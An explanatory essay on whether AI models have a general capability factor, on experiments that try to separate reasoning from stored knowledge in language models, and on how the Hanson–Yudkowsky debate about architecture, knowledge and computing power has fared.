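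Another argument for a general capacity is that *g* hardly depends on which tests people take. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that the *g* factors from separately designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. Such close agreement would be surprising if the tests measured nothing real, but Thomson's model also predicts it, because the total scores on different sets of tests are averages over much the same modules. In the example with 100 independent modules, the total on ten tests would correlate at about 0.91 with the total on ten different tests. With twenty tests in each set, the correlation would be 0.95.

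*g* also predicts how well people do at school and at work, and how long they live. But a number can be a useful predictor without being a cause. Van der Maas and colleagues contrast thermometers with economic indexes. Several poor thermometers agree because the temperature affects them all. An economic index summarises many figures and can be a good guide to what will happen next, but it doesn't make any company succeed.

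They object to *g* theory mainly because a century of research has not produced agreement on what *g* is. Candidates include brain size, working memory and the speed at which the brain handles information. *g* could still have a single cause despite this disagreement, since people measured temperature with thermometers long before anyone understood heat. But an engineer who wanted to raise *g* would need to know what to change.

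### Brains and genes

Brain research has not found a part of the brain responsible for *g*, a discovery that might have settled the matter. The review *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* describes a network spread over many regions, with frontal and parietal areas more important for fluid ability and the temporal lobes for crystallized ability. Measurements of brain structure and activity correlate with intelligence at only about 0.15 to 0.35, so they account for roughly 2–12% of the differences in intelligence between people.

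In 2012 Adam Hampshire and colleagues argued that human intelligence divides into several abilities that depend on different brain networks. Haier, Karama and colleagues (2014), in *Yes, but flaws remain*, criticised the study's factor analysis, poor sampling and restricted range of ability. Hampshire's group denied any substantial flaw. A restricted range matters because correlations between test scores shrink when the people in a sample have similar abilities. If only good students take part, differences in general ability will be small, and differences in particular talents will look larger by comparison.

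Soreq, Violante, Hampshire and colleagues (2021) later reported in *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* that a computer could tell from the state of a person's brain networks which of twelve tasks the person was doing. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Tasks with more closely correlated scores also produced more similar network states. We would expect this if each task draws on its own mixture of shared networks, but it doesn't rule out a general cause as well. If some people's brain cells sent signals faster, for example, this would help in every task, and the tasks would still produce different network states.

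Genetic studies leave a similar choice. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* examined genetic influences on twelve tests. On average, a common factor accounted for 46.8% of the genetic variation in a test, and the other 53.2% was specific to that test. The common factor was much more strongly related to verbal and numerical reasoning (a loading of 0.92) than to reaction time (0.26).

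A common genetic factor need not be a single biological mechanism. *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci* linked 148 places in the genome to general cognitive function, and scores based on many genetic variants predicted at most 4.3% of the differences between people in new samples. If each variant slightly affects a different set of brain processes, this is Thomson's model with genes in place of modules. The study also found genetic overlap with eyesight, high blood pressure and longevity, so some of what the tests share may be the general health of the body. Good health would be a real common cause of high scores, but improving it would be more like removing the drug in Hanson's concession, which dulls every ability, than like increasing a capacity that an engineer could go on raising.

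### The general factor in AI models

Researchers have tested thousands of language models, which learn by predicting text, on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. They can analyze the scores as if each model were a person and each benchmark were a mental test.

The first such study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and did not find one dominant factor. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, but three factors described them better than one. The three were comprehension, which explained 33% of the variation, predicting text (31%) and reasoning (17%). They correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so one change to a model may improve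 one ability and worsen another. But 29 models are very few for a study of this kind, and the statistical model fitted the data poorly.

Ilić and Gignac had far more data, starting with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and keeping 591 after removing apparent near-copies. The average correlation between twelve tests was 0.73, well above the human figure, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

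Ilić and Gignac had expected to find separate factors for fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialist knowledge, as in people. That factor model failed, and they settled on the general factor and a smaller factor combining knowledge and reading. One test they had chosen to measure fluid ability, in which a language model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene, correlated at 0.86 with a test of miscellaneous facts but only 0.45 with a test of quantitative reasoning. Labels from human psychology evidently don't apply to language models in any simple way. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models have learned.

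*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor that explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor. Ten models also took tests from human psychology, and their average result correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But their scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few for a precise figure, but picture puzzles of this kind are a classic measure of fluid ability in people, and the usual AI benchmarks may leave out abilities that don't follow the general factor.

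Krakauer asked whether the factor changes over time. He collected published scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. The first component explained 90% of the variation among the 19 models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% for those released in the next six months, and then to 64% for later models. The last period included models such as OpenAI's o1, which reason at length before answering and improved much more on hard mathematics than on general knowledge. Krakauer concluded that AI models are becoming more specialised beneath the general factor.

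The fall to 64% is weak evidence because the last period contains only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. The general factor also shrank only among models released at about the same time. When Krakauer added models in order of release without dropping the earlier ones, the first component's share on the same four benchmarks stayed above 90%.

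Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that most of the correlations turned negative, averaging −0.24, after he removed the general factor. Arithmetic alone explains that average, so it isn't evidence of a trade-off. His five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average score. What remains for each model must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this makes the average correlation about −0.25. There may still be real groups among the benchmarks, since hard mathematics and advanced science remained positively correlated, as did coding and simple arithmetic.

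### Why AI scores rise together

Some causes of the general factor in AI are known, because people built the models. One is the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, this number correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and the steepest gains came below about ten billion parameters.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate size from ability using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of difficult questions. The average correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he adjusted for model size. Size therefore explains part of the positive manifold but far from all of it, and the remaining correlation is about as strong as the average correlation between people's test scores.

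Kearns also found that one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. He regards this factor as largely a stand-in for model size. In his preferred analysis, which includes each model's size and converts the scores to a different scale, three factors replaced it, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. But when Kearns changed only the scale, he got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The new scale was therefore mostly responsible for breaking up the dominant factor.

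The scale matters because a benchmark score can't go above 100%, and a model that only guesses will still get some multiple-choice questions right. Progress on a benchmark therefore tends to follow an S-shaped curve. The same improvement in a model might raise its score from 50% to 60% on one test and from 96% to 97% on another. Kearns's conversion stretches out the ends of the scale to allow for this. The correction is sensible, but it means the number of general abilities we find in a set of models depends partly on how we scale their scores.

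Time has a similar effect to size. In a school with children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words because they are older. Newer AI models are likewise better than older ones at almost everything. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation on each benchmark. After he removed this trend, the first component's share of the variation across the five main benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%. That is still a strong general factor, so time isn't the whole explanation either.

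Training data could explain much of what is left. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which cover law, medicine, history and mathematics. A developer who gathers more or better text will improve a model in all these subjects, even if learning one doesn't help with another. On this explanation, the general factor would reflect how much the models know, which would support Hanson's view. But a better learning algorithm would also raise many scores at once, and factor analysis can't distinguish the two causes.

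Some models have also seen the test questions during training, a problem known as contamination. If one model's training text includes the answers to several benchmarks and another's doesn't, the first will score higher on all of them without being more capable, which strengthens the general factor. Contamination of a single benchmark weakens it, because only one score rises.

Finally, the result depends on the choice of tests. None of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests measured spatial ability, and they accept that this may have inflated the general factor. Yet the similarity of the tests doesn't seem to fully explain the high correlations. The verbal parts of a standard human IQ test are also similar, and they correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the models. Part of the gap comes from the length of the benchmarks, since luck affects scores less on long tests. On the six shortest,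 with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63.

### Differences between minds and the workings of one mind

Even a perfect general factor would describe how the members of a population differ, not how any one of them works. Suppose two AI companies use the same architecture. The first builds a small model that scores 50% in both mathematics and law, and a large one that scores 90% in both. The second builds two models of equal size and trains one mostly on mathematics and the other mostly on law, so each scores 90% in its main subject and 50% in the other. Mathematics and law scores then correlate perfectly among the first company's models and perfectly negatively among the second's. The correlations differ because of what the companies chose to build, even though all four models learn in the same way.

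Kearns doubts that AI models form a population in the sense that people do. Companies release the models that do well in their own tests, and the kinds of model they build change within months. A factor that researchers find this year may be gone next year because the industry has changed its priorities.

The same caution applies to people. Skilled typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, so speed and accuracy are correlated across typists. But when one typist hurries, she makes more mistakes. People with larger vocabularies also tend to be better at matrix puzzles, but that doesn't mean a person who learns a thousand new words will solve more puzzles. Van der Maas and colleagues argue that a single general factor across people does not imply a single intelligence module in the brain.

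A factor analysis also misses whatever everyone has in common. If all people had an identical general learning system, it could be responsible for nearly everything they know and would still contribute nothing to *g*. Yudkowsky believes that complex brain machinery is almost identical from person to person. If he is right, *g* can reflect only the small differences in how well that machinery runs, and we can't use *g* to estimate what a better design would achieve. But Hanson couldn't refute Yudkowsky by showing that *g* comes from independent modules, because a general learning system might have built those modules in everyone.

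For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a general capacity produces the correlated scores. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluators should measure how well an AI system performs across a wide range of tasks, without assuming that an underlying "intelligence" produces the results. Its measure, average performance over tasks, is nearly Hanson's definition of intelligence and is enough for choosing between two models. Building a better model also requires knowing which changes would raise the average. To find out, a developer has to change one part of a system at a time and see how many of its abilities change.

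## Whether reasoning can be separated from knowledge in trained models

Researchers can test whether a language model's reasoning is separable from its knowledge by deleting some of what it has stored, training another copy on different text, or giving it more time on the same question. If reasoning and knowledge are separate, each should be able to change while the other stays roughly the same. That result would fit Yudkowsky's view that general machinery lies beneath what a mind knows. If reasoning always fell along with knowledge, Hanson's view would look stronger.

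Some supposed tests of reasoning mostly test memory. *Measuring AI Reasoning (2026)* gives an example from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. The model must name the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something, and it can give the correct answer, "appeal to ignorance", by remembering a definition.

### Deleting memorized text

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that serve mainly to recite memorized text, using OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters. Their method relies on the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Slightly altering a part that most text depends on raises the average loss steeply, so a graph of that loss curves sharply. If only a few memorized passages depend on the part, altering it ruins those passages but hardly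 affects the average, and the graph is almost flat.

Merullo and colleagues removed the flattest components from three late layers of the model. Before the edit, it could complete 99.9% of a set of memorized passages word for word. Afterwards it could complete 3.4%. Its other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
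| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The model's scores fell most on rare facts. Its score on naming the heads of companies fell by 78%, while its score on naming the largest city in a country barely changed.

Surprisingly, arithmetic fell further than factual recall. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models used the same steps, and both correctly got 80 and 160. But when they added the three numbers, the original correctly got 260 and the edited model got 220. The edit also lowered the model's score on the mathematics part of a harder exam from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

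Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model memorized sums, as children memorize multiplication tables, or has a precise calculating mechanism that it uses for little other text, which would be a module in Hanson's sense. Either way, an edit can damage the model's calculation without damaging its planning, so mathematical ability has more than one part.

The logic scores may also overstate reasoning ability. In an example that Merullo and colleagues present as an improvement, the edited model wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true. It gets the right final answer only because it also groups the terms wrongly, which cancels the first mistake.

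Researchers also disagree about how much reasoning and factual knowledge share the same parameters. *Digital Metabolism (2026)* argues that the two are entangled. *Beyond Fixed Directions (2026)* accepts an earlier finding that a single direction in a model's internal activity can separate reasoning questions from factual ones. Both could be right, because a model could process the two kinds of question differently while using many of the same parameters.

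### Giving a model a separate memory

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built a separation between reasoning and knowledge into a model's architecture. An ordinary language model can't look up a familiar phrase, so it has to work out the meaning layer by layer. In one model, the first layers treated "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a country, and only the sixth layer identified the woman. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, added a memory called Engram, a huge table with entries for sequences of two or three words or word fragments, which the model looks up as it reads.

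When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in a trained model, the model kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual questions but 81–93% on reading comprehension. The model had never run without its table, so switching it off may also have disrupted the model more generally. For that reason, they focused on these two extremes and did not draw conclusions about tasks that mix several abilities.

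The table also seems to help the model reason, so engineers may not be able to remove it without weakening the model's reasoning. Cheng and colleagues compared the model with an ordinary one that had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation. The table raised the score on a set of trivia questions from 48.8% to 50.7%, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 50.9% to 55.9%. Their explanation is that the early layers no longer have to assemble familiar phrases, which leaves more of the network for reasoning. The fifth layer of the new model resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the ordinary one.

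A better memory can therefore improve reasoning without doing any reasoning itself. But models did best when about 20–25% of their spare parameters went to the table, and worse when much more did. *Let the Gate Decide (2026)* also cites later work in which this kind of memory helped with some scientific reasoning questions and hurt with others.

Reasoning can improve recall too. *Thinking to Recall (2026)* found that the facts a model writes down while reasoning help it recall an answer, even when those facts don't mention the answer. People similarly try to remember an actor's name by listing her films.

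### Training a model without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to keep facts out of a model from the start. They trained pairs of small models on the same text, but for one model in each pair they replaced the names of people, places and other things with labels such as PERSON184. The model trained on the labels could learn what winning an election involves, but not who had won which election.

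The largest "knowledgeless" model answered 3.8% of one set of factual questions correctly with no text to consult, compared with 40.3% for its ordinary counterpart. On a standard reading test, where both could read a passage containing the answer, the knowledgeless model scored 53.9% and the ordinary model 50.5%. The knowledgeless model also scored higher on questions about everyday physical situations, with 78.5% compared with 72.3%.

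These models can read and use common sense while knowing very little about specific people. But they still have other knowledge, because the training text kept its numbers, dates and all its information about how the world works. The labels may also have made the tests easier, since they show which words are names and which names belong to people. The largest model had only three billion parameters, and none of these tests needs a long chain of reasoning.

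### Whether practice at reasoning carries over

Developers can also try to improve a model's reasoning without teaching it many new facts. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts problems repeatedly, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If this improves a general ability to reason, practice in one subject should help with others.

*When Domains Interact (2026)* trained a model with four billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The model's score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 20 percentage points whichever subject it was trained on. Training on other subjects also raised its science score, though less readily. But its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly when it was trained on logic and puzzles.

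So the model's performance in mathematics improved with practice in any of the four subjects, while its performance in each of the other three improved less with practice outside that subject. Perhaps the model had already read a great deal of mathematics, and any practice at careful reasoning made it better at using what it had read. It may have read far fewer worked examples of the logic tasks and puzzles, so it had to learn how to do them by practising. If so, reinforcement learning partly brings out knowledge the model already has.

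The training method also affects how well skills transfer. *How and Why LLMs Generalize (2025)* compared reinforcement learning with training on worked solutions, which teaches a model to imitate them. When the training covered only mathematics, imitation pushed some unrelated skills below their starting level. Reinforcement learning preserved them better, but the gains outside mathematics were limited. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers (2026)* found that a model trained to find counterexamples improved on four other tests, all in mathematics, and that the improvement came from the reinforcement stage, not from imitation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning (2026)* argues that the conflicting findings can be reconciled, but describes the extent of transfer as "actively debated".

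*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that models learn methods of reasoning from documents that demonstrate them. Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each of five million training documents influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical problems, the influential documents rarely contained the answer but often showed how to solve such problems, for example with a formula or computer code. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of the same type.

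A model that solves a new problem this way applies a method learned from its training text rather than repeating a memorized answer, but such methods are knowledge too. A model can therefore reason without storing many facts and still get much of its ability from its training text.

### A small core that looks things up

If a model can do without most facts, developers might leave them out. In June 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge for greater ability. Such a model wouldn't store the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would vaguely recognise the name and could look the date up.

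Cohen and colleagues' models provide some support for this. When they gave a pair of models a tool for searching Wikipedia, the knowledgeless one used it for 56% of one set of questions and its twin for 41%, presumably because the knowledgeless model couldn't answer from memory. It also gave more correct answers (44.9% to 38.2%) and fewer answers that were unsupported by the text it found (13.2% to 21.5%).

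But searching takes knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) points out that a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can search efficiently. A doctor who has never heard of a disease can't look it up by name, and may not notice that a patient's symptoms call for a search. Recognising William the Conqueror as a king also takes knowledge, and a core would need an enormous amount of such partial knowledge to look things up as easily as Karpathy imagined.

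### Familiar questions with unfamiliar names

A model's score on a reasoning test can also depend on how familiar the material is. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote twelve questions about each. They then replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones that kept the logic intact. For example, if the original text listed nine injured and five dead, for a total of fourteen casualties, the new numbers also had to add up.

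All nine models tested did worse on reasoning questions when the invented details changed the answer. The largest drop for any question type was 15.7 points. But their wrong answers rarely matched the real article, so most of the mistakes didn't come from repeating what they had memorized.

The invented details also made reading comprehension harder. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, lost 7 points on reasoning questions and 7 points on questions whose answers appear in the text. So at least part of the drop on reasoning questions came from difficulty keeping track of unfamiliar people and places rather than reasoning about them.

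### Puzzles that need little knowledge

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to require no knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive worlds without instructions, so the test-taker also has to discover the goal.

Model size alone did not help much with the first version of the test. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model, reached only about 10%, while people consistently scored above 95%. A specialised version of OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem before answering, roughly matched people. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, GPT-4.5 scored 0%, and a May 2025 paper by Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3% for o3. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

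Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored below 1%. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

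AI has become far better in eighteen months at problems that require few facts, which is hard to explain if models just accumulate answers. But GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost 30 points when only the software around the model changed, so scores can depend heavily on that software. Companies can also train their models on similar puzzles, in which case a high score might reflect extensive practice, which Chollet would count as skill rather than intelligence.

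### Remembering facts and knowing when to guess

AA-Omniscience tests almost the opposite ability. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, wrote 6,000 questions that usually only an expert could answer, on 42 topics from law to software. The models have to answer from memory, and the instructions tell them not to guess. The score is

100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

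At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, which tied for the highest share. But it got about 49% wrong, so it scored about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and about 31% wrong, and its score of 4.8 was the highest.

The ranking differs considerably from rankings of general ability. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, did better than Kimi K2 Thinking, which was far ahead of it on most other tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on the firm's index of ten general tests but badly on this one. Part of the difference comes from guessing rather than knowledge, but gpt-oss-120b also recalled few of the facts. It gave about as many correct answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% right. Among open models, larger ones generally answered more questions correctly but were not consistently better at avoiding guesses.

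Being good at new puzzles doesn't seem to stop a model from guessing, either. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) puts the figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. A model's ability to recognize what it doesn't know seems to be partly separate from both reasoning and recall.

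### More thinking with the same knowledge

The simplest way to change a model's reasoning without changing its stored knowledge is to let it think for longer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 simple questions, arranged in groups of four that require the same skill but differ in their details. A model passes a group only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, so it needs sixteen correct answers. A model with a 95% chance of getting any one question right four times running would pass only about 81% of the groups, assuming its failures on different questions are independent.

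Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.1% of the groups in mathematics and rule-following at low effort and 97.5% at high effort. On questions about pictures, extra effort raised its result only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Reasoning can therefore improve greatly while knowledge stays fixed, but not on every kind of task. If a model has miscounted the mugs in a photograph, reasoning for longer from the wrong number is unlikely to help.

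Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar weakness in a memory game where the player searches boxes for hidden tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw only pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when it also had a description in words, though the words added no new information. People did about equally well either way.

The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' exam answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they passed only 85.8% of the groups. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%. People answered 90.8% of their questions correctly, but they tried only one per group, and nobody tested whether they could answer correctly sixteen times in a row. Kelly and colleagues chose only questions that some model had already got wrong, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail at simple things.

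The pattern of failures is more informative than the totals. Among the twelve best models, 61–85% of the four-question groups with any wrong answer had only one troublesome question, whereas a model that couldn't count should fail all four questions in a counting group. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version and nearly always answered the other three correctly. These models evidently have the skill, but certain details make them fail. Hanson would expect this of a mind that consists of many narrow parts, but a general ability that depends on unreliable visual perception could fail in the same way.

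### Whether a reasoner without knowledge could do research

Exact wording and facts about particular people, places and companies are the easiest to separate from reasoning. A model can lose most of them and still follow an argument, especially if it has the relevant text in front of it. Methods are much harder to separate. The edit that removed memorized passages also damaged arithmetic, and practice at reasoning seems to work best where a model has already read about suitable methods. None of these experiments removed language and common sense while leaving a model that could still reason.

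A reasoner with few facts could probably do some kinds of research. In parts of mathematics, a few pages can contain all the definitions a problem needs, and a computer can check the proof. Even there, the reasoner would need to know which methods had worked on similar problems. A chemist can look up the boiling point of a liquid, but only someone who knows a lot of chemistry will notice that a measured boiling point is strange and worth a month's work. Small chances of error also add up over a long project. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and nobody checks, a hundred steps will all be right only about 13% of the time.

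It also matters when the separation happens. Cohen and colleagues' models, which knew almost nobody's name, still learned from billions of words of text. Merullo and colleagues started with a fully trained model and then deleted some of what it had learned. Good imagined building a "baby Newton" first and educating it afterwards, but no one made these models that way. They learned to reason while learning a great deal else, and most of that knowledge may have been necessary to produce a good reasoner, even if the reasoner can later do without much of it.

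## Whether AI has advanced through architecture, knowledge or computing power

Hanson and Yudkowsky expected AI progress to come from very different sources, and enough has happened since 2008 to check their predictions. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson argued that most AI successes came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously", or when a project combined many small contributions. His example was Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He therefore expected content and computing power to matter far more than architecture in future machines.

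Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that intelligence is mostly about architecture and that architecture is "mostly about deep insights". In 2011 he thought one or two such insights might be enough for a machine to outgrow everyone else. He also expected it to need very little hardware. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a long online assessment of both men's predictions, he roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. ("Foom" was his word for a fast, local takeoff.)

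They also disagreed about several narrower matters:

| | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-entered knowledge such as Cyc's | Hopeless | Promising |
| Sharing knowledge and improvements between AI projects | Difficult, because each project has its own design | Fairly easy, because designs will converge |
| First human-level minds on computers | Programs that people write | Slightly more likely to be copies of human brains |

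Yudkowsky was closer on the last of these. AI has advanced enormously, and nobody is near copying a human brain.

### Knowledge typed in by hand

Lenat launched Cyc in 1984, expecting it to start learning for itself once people had typed in enough knowledge. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) reports that the project grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough, but the project never achieved one.

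Many of Cyc's assertions were too obvious for an encyclopedia. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the examples that an apple falls if you let go of it and that an apple is not bigger than a person. Cyc was then 31 years old, and its developers had only just decided it was ready for commercial use. It found customers, and people can check how it reached a conclusion, which is hard to do with a language model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus didn't expect anyone to use Cyc in place of language models, but he argued in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that researchers still had to achieve Lenat's goal of getting machines to reason about common sense.

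Systems that learn from text have since overtaken Cyc at almost everything. Hanson said in 2008 that if knowing lots of things mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge, but none of the leading ones needed to. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format.

Yudkowsky won this argument, although language models now contain far more knowledge than Cyc ever did. They learned it from text, which was of little use to machines until researchers had an algorithm that could learn from it.

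### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero looked like the opposite of Cyc, since nobody gave it any human knowledge of Go beyond the rules. The original AlphaGo had one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and it learned first from the games of human experts. AlphaGo Zero used one network for both jobs. In each position, the network suggested moves and a search looked ahead to find the best ones. Training then adjusted the network to suggest those moves sooner, which helped the search find even better ones. The program repeated this over millions of games against itself. After three days of training, it beat the original AlphaGo 100 games to 0 while using less computing power, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017).

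Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program got stronger when its developers discarded the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. He had understood Hanson to believe that AI would need many specialised parts from many companies, yet one laboratory built AlphaGo Zero from a few general ones. Go programs had also gone from never beating a professional to far surpassing any human in about two years, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, but thought it showed how much a better architecture could do.

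Hanson replied that computer scientists had been finding simple, general tools for decades. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists and fitting lines to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool and expected more, but he thought a machine able to do most jobs in the economy would need a very complicated combination of them. A reader who leaned towards Hanson's view said he would move somewhat strongly towards Yudkowsky's if there were a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, or long-run data showing that AI systems became more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that such evidence would be the most relevant.

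Even some other games are harder than Go to learn without human help. DeepMind's later program for *StarCraft II*, a video game in which players can't see everything their opponents do, began by learning from human games. So AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a better design can replace human knowledge in some fields, but we can't infer much from it about how many fields are like Go.

### One design and a great deal of text

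The data that Hanson's reader had asked for came from language models. Nearly all of them use the *transformer*, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. In its central operation, attention, the network calculates how relevant the other words are to each word and mixes in information from them accordingly. In "The pilot thanked the mechanic because the engine she had repaired ran well", a model can use attention to connect "she" with the mechanic. The network has dozens of layers of the same kind. Developers train it to predict the next word or word fragment, adjusting its parameters after each batch of text.

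This design contains no module for grammar, law or chemistry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the many techniques aimed at specific abilities mostly harness the intelligence produced by one much simpler process, which is training a predictor on a very large body of data. From afar, he says, people might think engineers build modern AI from those techniques.

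Hanson's module argument assumed that improving one part of a system would help only with the tasks that use it. A better transformer can help with text, speech and images at once, which counts against his argument. This isn't decisive, because a trained network may still contain thousands of narrow mechanisms that nobody designed. But a single learning process would have built them all, and Hanson doubted that such a "master trick" existed.

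Language models also fit poorly with Yudkowsky's view. An untrained transformer can't do anything useful, and it becomes capable only after training on a large share of what people have written. Developers take great care over that content. The paper on Google's PaLM 2, a language model from 2023, lists 18 people who worked on data, fewer who worked on architecture, and more who worked on infrastructure, which includes running the computers. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than any desktop from 2008 could supply.

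Yudkowsky has nevertheless said that reality turned out to be "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". He means that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than even he had argued it would. He recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without a special "Car Design Cortex", but *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* could not find that remark in the published debate. It did find his prediction that a human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, but that prediction is about the breadth of the AI's abilities rather than the simplicity of its design.

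Yudkowsky's statement is fair about generality, since Hanson did not expect one simple design to learn so many skills. But the two also disagreed about content and computing power, and on both, language models look much more like what Hanson described. Yudkowsky has also said he was surprised by how much systems improved when developers simply gave them more computing power.

### Who predicted better

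The 2023 assessment judged that Hanson had done slightly better overall. It gave Yudkowsky the points for Cyc and brain copies, and Hanson the points for the importance of computing power, the convergence of AI designs and the ease of sharing improvements. It left open two of the most important questions, whether content matters more than architecture and whether progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones.

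Readers disputed several of these judgements. One said that engineers still can't easily transfer knowledge between two language models, and that companies mostly train each new model from scratch, as Yudkowsky might have expected. Another answered that engineers can combine two models by averaging their parameters, but only if both began from the same partly trained network. Engineers can also train one model on another's answers, even if the two have different designs. Hanson was right that people would share methods easily, but sharing what a model has learned is harder than the assessment suggested.

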